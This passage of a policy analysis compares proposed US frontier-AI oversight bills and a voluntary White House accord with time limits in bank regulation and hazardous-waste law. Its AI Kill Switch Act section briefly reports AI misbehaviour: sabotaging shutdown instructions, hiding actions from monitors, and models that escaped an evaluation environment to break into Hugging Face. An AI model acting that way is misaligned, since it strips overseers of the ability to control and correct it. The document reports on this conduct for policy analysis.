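The Secretary may have to show less than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which doesn't necessarily require the disaster itself to be close. On this reading, a model that thieves could easily steal and use to build a weapon might qualify before anyone had tried to steal it. A court might read the phrase more narrowly.

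An emergency order would still require that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* contrasts this threshold with the reporting rules, under which a developer must report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The government would learn about many incidents that it could not answer with an emergency order.

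Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out improvised uses of other laws. For example, Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Companies would gain a predictable procedure, but the government would have no obvious fallback once an order lapsed.

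### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to write a rule requiring major developers to be able to shut down their systems. Developers would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days, but they would not need permission to release a model.

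The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had happened. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would instead have to predict a catastrophe.

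A shutdown order under this bill has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is automatically denied. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that disobeys could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. If the government delays after issuing an order, the system stays off, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the company could eventually turn it back on.

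The definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu's office cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but OpenAI could argue that this exception covers the break-in because it began during an evaluation. The government could reply that the test ended when the models left the closed environment. Congress could settle this by stating that the exception ends when a model reaches a real outside system.

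The bill may also miss models that a company uses only internally. It applies to companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model still in internal use has no customers or revenue, even if it is the company's most dangerous model. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed the bill as in committee in late August.

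### Government access before release

A bill introduced by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available. The bill, S. 5061, had not advanced beyond introduction when PolicyRisk summarised it.

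The bill requires access, and the summary does not mention approval. The company could apparently release the model on day 21 even if the NSA had not finished its tests. If the tests revealed a serious danger on day 20, the government would need some other legal power to stop the release. The bill would work best alongside an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, with the NSA's findings as evidence.

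A bill text that Warner's office published in July (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do. It covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easier to apply, but the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. As developers get more capability from the same computing power, dangerous models could fall below that threshold, but a definition based on capability would still cover them.

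The Trump administration has preferred voluntary review. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days for the review and the final version allows 30. A company that declines the review, or ignores its results, may still release its model.

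### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

The wording resembles the standard in the FRONTIER Act, but that act lets the Secretary stop the model first and justify the decision at a hearing afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first, and the model would presumably stay in use until the judge ruled.

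Going to court first would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked, because a judge has no commercial stake in the outcome and is less exposed to political pressure than a cabinet member. But judges rarely have the expertise to assess a frontier model. Even an urgent case takes days, and the models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly operated on their own for days.

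Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Its outside evaluators would need no licence, which would make it easier for a company to choose a friendly one. But evaluations could also begin without waiting for the government to license anyone, avoiding the long delay built into the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it, but its reply did not address the complaint about proof in court. Six weeks later, Amodei's principles for legislation included a power to block models that present an unacceptable risk, which seems to go further than the draft.

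### What happens when officials do nothing

Officials may fail to act because they are short of staff, divided or reluctant to confront a powerful company. The effect of inaction depends on the scheme and how far the process has gone.

| Scheme | What the government fails to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | License a verifier | The duty to hire one never begins |
| FRONTIER Act | Issue a final order in time | The provisional order lapses and work may resume |
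| FRONTIER Act | Renew a final order | Work may resume after 90 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Answer a developer's request to lift an order within 14 days | The order stays in force until it expires |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Write the rule on shutdown capability | Developers have no duty to maintain one |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Answer a request to reconsider within five days | The request fails and the order stays in force |
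| Secure A.I. Development Act | Finish testing within 21 days | The developer may apparently release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Take the developer to court | The model stays in use |

A lack of response can prolong a halt, but it cannot start one under any of these schemes. Someone has to decide that a particular model is dangerous, or that a particular incident qualifies, and then act against the company. None of the schemes would automatically stop a developer whose safeguards were two years late.

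Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die by default. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and restart the committee process.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers in the accord: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, or "morally binding", and leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

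The accord had no dates at first. A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December to agree a timetable. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Reviews by company boards are also due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

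Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. It may go on training, using and selling its models. The White House could criticise the company publicly or give more support to binding legislation, but the accord does not commit the government to either. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor describing the accord as "nonbinding".

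A company can also meet the December deadline just by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything. The common standards for controls are due a month later, so auditors will have to begin without them or wait. The accord sets no consequence for an unfavourable audit.

The accord's great advantage is speed. Companies are due to have auditors 93 days after signing, while the first verification report under the FRONTIER Act could take more than two years. The audits could also help a later law start sooner, because firms that audit the six companies in 2027 would gain experience that a licensed verifier needs. But the six signatories are large companies that face close public attention. A binding deadline would matter most for a company that has fallen behind its rivals and badly wants to catch up, because a voluntary one will have the least effect there.

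### The case against binding rules

When the administration announced the accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had argued for a "light-touch" approach a year earlier. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes a draft bill that would let companies request waivers from certain federal regulations. The government could grant the waivers for two years at a time to encourage innovation.

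Cruz's plan treats regulation as needing a check. If a rule written for older technology blocks a useful product, a waiver lets the company try it while officials watch the results. This is reasonable for many ordinary rules. The waivers also expire, unlike the exceptions that Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allow when rivals are careless. But two years is a long time to waive any rule that guards against frontier risks. At the rate METR measured in November, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that period.

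Supporters of the FRONTIER Act share some of the concern about innovation. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte) that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves smaller ones free to build products. The bill's spending thresholds support his argument, since a start-up that has spent $200 million on AI would not need a safety framework or a verifier, although it would have to publish reports if it trained a frontier model.

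The objection to stopping by default is stronger, because the Under Secretary's office does not exist yet and would have to write three sets of regulations in its first 180 days. If developers had to stop until it approved their models, a late regulation or an unfilled post could halt every frontier developer in the US. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by delaying the verification duty until the government acts. Congress could instead write into the law a simple temporary requirement that takes effect if the regulations are late, so that neither developers nor the government could gain much by waiting.

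## Time limits for failing banks

Since 1991, US banking law has come closer to requiring an automatic halt than any of the AI bills in Congress would. As a bank's capital falls, its regulator has to impose tighter restrictions, and once capital reaches the lowest level, the regulator has 90 days to take the bank over or justify leaving it open. Congress wrote this rule, called prompt corrective action, after regulators had let insolvent lenders keep operating for most of a decade.

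### Forbearance in the savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits at banks, and a separate government insurer covered thrifts. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent at the end of 1982. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but their insurer had $6.3 billion.

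Regulators chose forbearance, which means not enforcing a rule against a firm that has broken it, usually in the hope that the firm will recover. They also lowered the minimum capital for a thrift from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982. Looser accounting rules made thrifts look healthier by letting them, for example, spread certain losses over ten years or count a rise in the value of their offices as capital.

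The bet had some basis, since interest rates did fall after 1982 and some thrifts recovered. But the owners of an insolvent thrift had little left to lose, and the insurer would bear any further losses. Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*, describes how many of them gambled on speculative loans to regain solvency. The thrifts that failed later in the decade had more than doubled their assets between 1982 and 1985. These thrifts also weakened healthy competitors by bidding up the interest paid on deposits. In 1987, solvent thrifts in Texas had to pay half a percentage point more than thrifts elsewhere.

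The best-known estimate of the cost of delay comes from the Congressional Budget Office. A letter in American Banker, *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, explains the method. The Office studied 1,130 thrifts that regulators had closed since 1980 or were expected to close in 1991. On average, these thrifts had been insolvent for 38 months. The Office modelled the market value of each thrift's assets and debts when it first became insolvent, to include losses not yet in the accounts. Prompt closure would have cost $61 billion in 1990 dollars, compared with an actual cost of $127 billion, so the delay cost $66 billion. Allowing for the thrifts that recovered lowered the estimate by only $1.5 billion.

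Most studies found that forbearance was especially costly, though Thomson cites one, by Benston and Carhill, that suggested otherwise. DeGennaro and Thomson followed 952 thrifts that were short of capital at the end of 1979. Regulators had closed 362 of them by July 1992. Delaying those closures cost more than twice what it would have cost to deal with all 952 thrifts in 1980. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, by Curry and Shibut, puts the total cost of the crisis from 1986 to 1995 at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion.

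These comparisons wrongly assume that regulators could have acted promptly. The insurer could not have afforded it, neither the president nor Congress was willing to provide the money in the early 1980s, and a strict deadline would not have changed either fact.

Bank regulators had more money but were also reluctant to act. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 cases of banks that were struggling to meet capital standards. It found that in about half of them, supervision had neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying causes. Regulators could choose among many enforcement tools and preferred to work informally with the banks. Congress limited that choice in December 1991.

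### The capital ladder

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners. A bank with $100 in assets and $95 in debts has $5 of capital, so it can lose $5 before its depositors or their insurer lose anything. Prompt corrective action sorts banks into five categories by their capital ratios. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the ratios that applied during the financial crisis of 2008:

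| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
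| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, and the leverage ratio is that capital divided by the bank's average total assets. Risk-weighting counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe bond. In 2015 regulators raised the Tier 1 thresholds and added another measure, but kept the leverage thresholds and the 2% floor.

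A bank's worst capital ratio decides its category. GAO gives the example of a fast-growing bank that is undercapitalised because its leverage ratio is 3.5%, even though it has 9% total capital and 6% Tier 1 capital.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, no bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. Once a bank is undercapitalised, it generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to decide on it. The regulator may accept the plan only if it rests on realistic assumptions and is likely to work. Any company that controls the bank must also guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, with liability of up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank's average assets may not grow from one quarter to the next, and it generally may not open branches, buy companies or enter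 new lines of business.

If a bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, the regulator must take at least one of a long list of steps, such as ordering the bank to sell shares, merge, shrink, pay lower interest on deposits or dismiss its directors. It must take certain steps, including ordering a share sale or merger, unless it decides that they would not help. The bank cannot pay bonuses to senior executives without the regulator's written approval.

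The regulator must also treat a bank as significantly undercapitalised if it fails to submit an acceptable plan on time, or to carry one out, even if its capital has not fallen any further. Missing a safeguard milestone therefore triggers escalation automatically, although the regulator still chooses which measures to impose.

Regulators can apply stricter treatment for reasons other than capital. If a bank is in an unsafe condition, they may treat it roughly as if it were one category lower, after giving it notice and a chance of a hearing. But they can't use this power to treat a bank as critically undercapitalised, so they can't use it to start the 90-day clock.

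### The 90-day limit and its extensions

When a bank becomes critically undercapitalised, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who winds the bank up, or a conservator, who runs it temporarily. Appointing a conservator requires the FDIC's agreement.

The regulator may take a different action, such as giving a buyer more time, if it documents why this would better serve the law's purpose. That purpose is to resolve the bank's problems at the least long-term cost to the deposit insurance fund. The FDIC, which runs the fund, must agree in writing. The decision expires after at most 90 days, and the regulator must then make a new one or put the bank into receivership or conservatorship.

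The regulator can't keep renewing forever. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell into that category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The one exception has several conditions:

- The bank's assets exceed its debts.
- It has substantially complied with an approved plan that requires steady improvement in its capital.
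- It is profitable, or its earnings are rising in a way the regulator expects to last.
- It is reducing the share of its loans that borrowers are not repaying.
- The head of the regulator and the chair of the FDIC both certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail.

The law sets no final date for this exception, though the 90-day renewals apparently still apply. Very few banks with almost no capital could meet all these conditions.

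Banking law requires officials to renew a failing bank's permission to stay open, whereas the 90-day renewals in the FRONTIER Act extend the order to stop. To keep the bank open, an official must sign a document explaining why and persuade a second agency each time. Congress has amended the law several times, most recently in 2010 according to the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action*, without changing these time limits.

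However, only the lowest category has a limit on how long a bank can stay in it. A bank can be undercapitalised for years if it follows an approved plan and its capital does not fall further.

### One bank on the way down

Suppose a bank has assets of about $1 billion, much of it in loans to property developers who stop repaying. Its risk-weighted ratios never put it in a lower capital category than its leverage ratio does, and its tangible equity equals its Tier 1 capital.

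| Date | Capital as a share of assets | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | 5.5% | The bank is well capitalised. |
| 30 October 2024 | 3.5% | It becomes undercapitalised. Dividends stop and it may not grow. |
| 14 December 2024 | 3.2% | Its restoration plan is due, and it submits one. |
| 30 January 2025 | 2.6% | It becomes significantly undercapitalised. The regulator orders it to sell shares, but nobody buys them. |
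| 12 February 2025 | 2.5% | The regulator's decision on the plan is due. It rejects the plan as unrealistic. |
| 6 April 2025 | 1.8% | The bank becomes critically undercapitalised and the 90-day clock starts. |
| 5 June 2025 | 1.7% | It must stop paying holders of its subordinated debt, who rank behind other creditors. |
| 5 July 2025 | 1.6% | The regulator must take over the bank or get the FDIC to agree to an alternative. |
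| 3 October 2025 | 1.5% | The first alternative expires. The regulator needs a new decision and the FDIC's agreement. |
| 1 January 2026 | 1.4% | The second expires. The quarter that tests the bank's average capital begins. |
| 1 April 2026 | 1.3% | The quarter is over, and the regulator must appoint a receiver. |

With no extensions, the bank closes on 5 July 2025, about eight months after it became undercapitalised. With every ordinary extension, it stays open until 1 April 2026, 360 days after it reached the lowest category. The AI developer in the earlier example also had 360 days, but the bank's regulator would have had to justify the delay in writing three times. The regulator could not delay closure a fourth time, because the exception requires an approved plan and this bank has none.

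### How the rule worked after 2007

Few banks failed in the decade before 2007, so the financial crisis was the first real test. GAO examined every bank that fell below the capital thresholds between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 in all. By the end of that period:

- 270 had failed, and every one of them caused a loss to the insurance fund.
- 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks.
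- 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the fund.
- 30 were open and out of trouble.

Only about one bank in 20 had clearly recovered. Nearly half of the 270 had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less before they failed, which left many little time to carry out a restoration plan. Another 25 banks failed without ever falling below the thresholds.

GAO found that the median loss was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that went through the process and 29.1% for those that did not. After GAO controlled for the banks' financial condition, the process was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

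This is weak evidence about the rule as a whole. The comparison group has only 25 banks, which differed in other ways, and all of them operated under the same law. They may have held more capital because they knew about the thresholds. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often do this to avoid mandatory action. A comparison among failed banks also leaves out any banks that the rule kept from failing.

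Regulators also thought the 90-day limit made closures more orderly. It gave potential buyers time to inspect a bank's books, which FDIC officials said led to higher bids. State regulators, who often face strong pressure to leave a local bank open, could point to a federal law that required them to close it. These views come from the people who run the system, but they are plausible and specific.

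*When time is not on our side* (Cole and White, 2017) estimates what earlier closure would have saved for 433 banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014. On its stricter measures of capital, which take more account of bad loans, the banks fell below the 2% line an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed, according to Florida Atlantic University, where Cole worked. The delay may have cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of the total cost of the closures.

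In the Budget Office's study of the 1980s, delay accounted for 52% of the cost. The later figure is lower, even as an upper estimate, so the rule may have helped. But the comparison is rough because the two studies use different methods and cover different kinds of lender.

Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015), in *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, compared bank failures in 1986 to 1992 with those in 2007 to 2013. Banks had more capital in the later period, yet the FDIC's losses were much larger. One possible explanation, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, is that prompt corrective action relies on accounting figures that respond too slowly. The economic shock was also more severe in the later crisis, so the larger losses do not show that the rule made things worse.

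### Why the clock started late

A loan can go bad long before the bank records a loss on it. GAO found that at the start of 2008, borrowers were behind on loans equal to about 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.25% at similar healthy banks. By the time such losses reduce a bank's capital below the threshold, the bank may be beyond saving. Managers also have some control over when to recognise a loss, and so over when the time limit starts.

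Supervisors often knew a bank was in trouble before it failed. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing. Those banks joined the list a median of 631 days before they failed. The law also requires an inspector general, an agency's independent watchdog, to investigate any failure that causes a large loss to the insurance fund (the current cutoff is normally $50 million). GAO used these reviews to check how regulators had responded to their early warnings, and found that they acted reliably only where the law left them little choice. In many cases they took no formal action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or fell below the thresholds.

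GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as bad loans or a heavy concentration in one kind of lending. GAO tested a model that combined several of these signs. For banks that failed without falling below the capital thresholds, the model estimated about a 20% chance of failure within a year, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. This would have been a useful warning, but a trigger set at 20% would also apply to many banks that were going to survive. Regulators have to weigh the harm of restricting those banks against the harm of missing banks that will fail. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Verner, 2026) notes that critics accuse supervisors both of waiting too long and of restricting credit too much.

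The three large bank failures of spring 2023 were a more extreme case. Silicon Valley Bank had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank record such bonds at their original cost if it plans to hold them until they mature. By the end of 2022, the bank had about $15 billion of losses on these bonds that did not count against its capital, while its parent company had about $16 billion of equity. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Regulators closed Signature Bank two days later and First Republic on 1 May.

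All three counted as well capitalised until they collapsed, so neither the 45-day deadline for a plan nor the 90-day limit ever began. If the rules had counted the losses on Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, its capital would have been under 1% of its assets, and the 90-day limit would have begun months before the run. But many other banks also had large unrecorded bond losses, and most of them survived. A trigger strict enough to catch Silicon Valley Bank might have closed some of those too.

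Supervisors had already criticised Silicon Valley Bank's handling of interest-rate risk and its ability to meet withdrawals. Evaluators embedded in AI companies, modelled on bank supervisors, may also notice problems early, but their warnings will do little to enforce a dwell limit if its clock depends on a different measurement that has not yet changed.

### What carries over to AI

Even with its delays, capital is a far better trigger than anything available for AI. Every bank reports the same capital ratios every quarter, so a regulator can compare any bank with the 2% line. There is no common scale for measuring dangerous AI capabilities, as the dispute over Anthropic's research threshold showed.

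A late trigger would also matter more for AI than for banks. By Cole and White's measure, regulators closed banks 12 to 18 months late. At the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would grow 10- to 32-fold over that period.

To close a bank, the FDIC takes control, pays insured depositors and sells the bank or its assets, often to a competitor that reopens the branches within days. There is no established procedure like this for a frontier AI developer. A law would have to specify who takes charge of the model weights and computing power, and whether customers may keep using older models. It could also provide for a conservator, as banking law does, who might keep existing services running while training stops. The comparison with banks is limited, though, because a stolen copy of a model's weights would still work after its developer had shut down.

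The rules for extensions should be easier to copy. An AI law could let a regulator extend a dwell limit only for 90 days at a time, with written reasons and a second agency's agreement, and require much stronger evidence after 270 days. In banking, the second agency is the FDIC, whose insurance fund pays when a bank fails, so it has a reason to refuse an extension that would increase the loss. The thrifts' insurer in the 1980s was not independent, because it answered to the same board that chartered and regulated the thrifts. No public body currently bears the cost of an AI disaster as the FDIC bears the cost of a bank failure, so Congress would have to give the second agency another reason to be strict.

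The rules for undercapitalised banks may be even more useful, because they restrict growth immediately. Under similar rules, an AI developer that reached a middle rung might have 45 days to submit a plan for finishing its safeguards, and it would not be allowed to train a more capable model until a regulator accepted the plan. If it missed the deadline, the restrictions of the next rung would apply. Regulators would still need to establish that the developer had reached the first rung, but after that they would only have to check whether it had submitted an acceptable plan.

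Enforcement would probably be harder. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive financial help or extra time. During the 2008 crisis, regulators used emergency powers to support some large banks because they feared that their failure would undermine confidence in the whole system. The 270 banks that failed after going through prompt corrective action had median assets of $263 million. The leading AI developers are far larger than those banks, and a government might hesitate to halt even one.

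## Hazardous waste bans that took effect if the regulator was late

The time limits on failing banks work only because regulators have already written the rules that define a failing bank. A regulator can also cause delay earlier, by never finishing the rules. In 1984 Congress addressed that problem for hazardous waste by giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a series of deadlines for issuing treatment standards. If EPA was late, companies would have to stop burying untreated waste, partly or completely. Lawyers call a strict default rule that takes effect when an agency misses its deadline a "hammer."

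### Why Congress lost patience

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 gave EPA 18 months to write standards for hazardous waste sites. EPA issued the first set in 1980, about two years late, and essentially completed the package in mid-1982. *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* (Rosbe and Gulley, 1984) reports that EPA had also failed to keep its promises to extend its rules to smaller producers of waste and to deal with the burning of waste as fuel by late 1981. At hearings in 1983, many members of Congress complained that EPA was unable or unwilling to finish the job.

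President Reagan signed the amendments on 8 November 1984. Earlier environmental laws had mostly set broad goals and left the technical decisions to EPA. These amendments were as detailed as regulations, because Congress had to write the rules that would apply if the agency produced none.

### Five dates and two hammers

The main target was land disposal, which includes landfills, waste ponds, injection wells and underground mines. It was much cheaper than burning or chemically treating waste, but the sites tended to leak into groundwater. After the date set for each group of wastes, a company could use land disposal only if it had treated the waste to EPA's standard or had shown EPA that the waste would not escape.

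The periods below come from the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* and all run from the day of signing. The last column draws on the final rule in the series, EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Third Third Scheduled Wastes* (1990).

| Deadline | Wastes | Default without an EPA standard | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1986 (24 months) | Solvents and dioxins | Ban, except for deep wells | Issued its rule on 7 November |
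| 8 July 1987 (32 months) | The "California list", mostly liquids containing cyanide, toxic metals, strong acid or PCBs | Ban, except for deep wells | Issued a rule that day for some of the wastes |
| 8 August 1988 (45 months) | First third of the remaining listed wastes | Partial restriction | Issued a rule that day for some of the wastes |
| 8 June 1989 (55 months) | Second third | Partial restriction | Issued a rule that day for some of the wastes |
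| 8 May 1990 (66 months) | Everything left | Full ban, including deep wells | Issued its rule that day |

EPA called the partial restriction the "soft hammer". A company could still put untreated waste in a landfill or pond, but the site had to meet the requirements for new facilities, which generally meant two liners, groundwater monitoring and a system for collecting leaks. The producer of the waste also had to certify that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative to the site. There were no new restrictions on deep wells at this stage.

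The "hard hammer" of May 1990 would have closed all of these routes, and Rosbe and Gulley thought it might also be very hard to undo. They read the law to mean that if EPA missed the last date for a waste, it would lose the power to approve any method of land disposal for that waste later. The wording suggested to them that Congress had intended this, but they thought the result might be irrational if Congress also wanted some land disposal to continue. EPA read the law less strictly. It thought a company could still use land disposal after the hard hammer took effect if the company proved that its waste would not leave the site, and that EPA could still grant temporary extensions.

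### How close EPA came

EPA issued all five land disposal rules on time, the first one day early and the other four on the deadline. Rosbe and Gulley had doubted that the agency could keep up. They counted more than 30 sets of regulations and more than 50 deadlines in the amendments as a whole, most of them within two years.

In July 1987 EPA set treatment standards for PCBs and some related chemicals, but it had none ready for cyanides and metals, so Congress's own ban took effect for those. The ban was workable because Congress had set numerical limits, such as 1,000 milligrams of cyanide per litre, and a company could treat its waste until it fell below the limit.

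In 1988 and 1989 EPA left some wastes under the soft hammer. It also moved several difficult kinds into the last group, including certain wastes mixed with radioactive material. Much of the hardest work was therefore left for the May 1990 deadline, the only one that would trigger a full ban if EPA missed it. The final rule covered 349 listed wastes and any unlisted waste that was toxic, corrosive, flammable or explosive enough to count as hazardous. EPA published its proposal on 22 November 1989, which left five and a half months to hear objections and finish the rule.

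EPA met the deadline, then gave every company three more months to comply. The law let it postpone a ban when the country lacked treatment capacity. EPA used that power even for wastes where its data showed enough capacity, on the grounds that companies could not arrange to use it immediately. That reason was sensible, but the extension shows that a regulator can meet a strict deadline for writing a rule and still delay when companies must obey it.

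### Waivers that ran out

The law allowed two kinds of postponement and limited both.

- **A national variance** covered a particular waste across the country for up to two years. EPA had to base the new date on when enough treatment, recovery or safe disposal capacity would first be available.
- **An individual extension** lasted up to one year, and EPA could renew it once for up to one more. The applicant had to have a binding contract to build or otherwise provide the capacity, and to show that circumstances beyond its control had kept it from being ready. EPA had to invite public comment and consult the states affected.

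A company could use the variance and the extensions one after the other, for up to four years in total. For a waste in the last group, a full national variance would run from 8 May 1990 to 8 May 1992, a first extension to 8 May 1993 and a renewal to 8 May 1994, after which the company could not get more time. Throughout that period, any landfill or pond that took the untreated waste had to meet the requirements for new facilities, which provided some extra protection.

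These sunset clauses are stricter than the exception for a failing bank that its regulators certify as viable, because that exception has no final date. EPA still used the longer variance freely. On the day of the last deadline, EPA (1990) announced that wastes needing new treatment capacity would have until May 1992, the full two years.

Congress also foresaw that companies might keep their waste in tanks and wait, so it banned storage of the restricted wastes except to gather enough for proper treatment, recovery or disposal. Under EPA's rules, the agency had to prove during the first year of storage that a company was storing waste for some other reason, and after that the company had to prove that it was not.

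### Proving that waste will not escape

A company that did not want to treat its waste could file what became known as a no-migration petition. The company had to demonstrate "to a reasonable degree of certainty" that no hazardous constituents would leave the site for as long as the waste remained hazardous, which for some metals is indefinitely.

For injection wells, EPA had companies demonstrate this through modelling. A company could show either that for 10,000 years the injected fluid would not move upwards out of the rock layer meant to hold it, or, using a chemical model, that the waste would be harmless by the time it reached the edge of that layer. It also had to show that the well was mechanically sound. For other sites, approval lasted only as long as the site's permit, or at most ten years if the site was operating under temporary status.

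Rosbe and Gulley, lawyers at a private firm, thought the burden might be "virtually insurmountable". They expected many companies to invest in treatment or press EPA for reasonable treatment standards. If so, the petition's main effect would be to make treatment look attractive. EPA did make an impossible-sounding standard usable by replacing "as long as the waste remains hazardous" with a fixed period of 10,000 years and a type of model that its staff could check. Developers who must prove an AI system safe have no comparable model of how it will behave.

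### What the courts found

Companies and environmental groups both challenged the rules. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia generally upheld the first rule, on solvents and dioxins (Environmental Law Reporter, *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. EPA*, 1989). A year later, the court ruled that EPA had unlawfully exempted a waste containing zinc from the restrictions (Environmental Law Reporter, *American Petroleum Inst. v. EPA*, 1990).

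The last rule drew 14 petitions. In *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1992), the D.C. Circuit rejected industry's complaints that EPA had demanded too much treatment, but agreed with several complaints from the other side. EPA had let companies dilute some wastes without establishing that this removed the danger, so the court struck down that part of the standard. It sent back the standards for lead and chromium because EPA seemed to have relied on data that did not support its conclusions. It also told EPA to reconsider an exemption for some wastes burned in industrial furnaces.

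In these two cases, the faults mostly made the rules too weak, as one might expect when an agency must publish something by a fixed day or face angry companies. But the judges did not blame the deadline, and courts also find mistakes in rules that agencies took years to write. The court left most of the last rule in place.

EPA also corrected a hasty proposal before the deadline. For wastes that count as hazardous because of their properties, it had proposed limits borrowed from its work on other wastes. It revised the limits after companies sent in data showing that they could not meet them.

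### Hammers and ordinary deadlines

Most deadlines that Congress sets for agencies have no hammer. If the agency is late, someone has to sue, and a judge may then order it to act. Agencies miss these deadlines very often. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, collects several measures:

- EPA was late with 256 of 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required, or 76%.
- Across agencies, Gersen and O'Connell found that rules came out an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days for significant ones.
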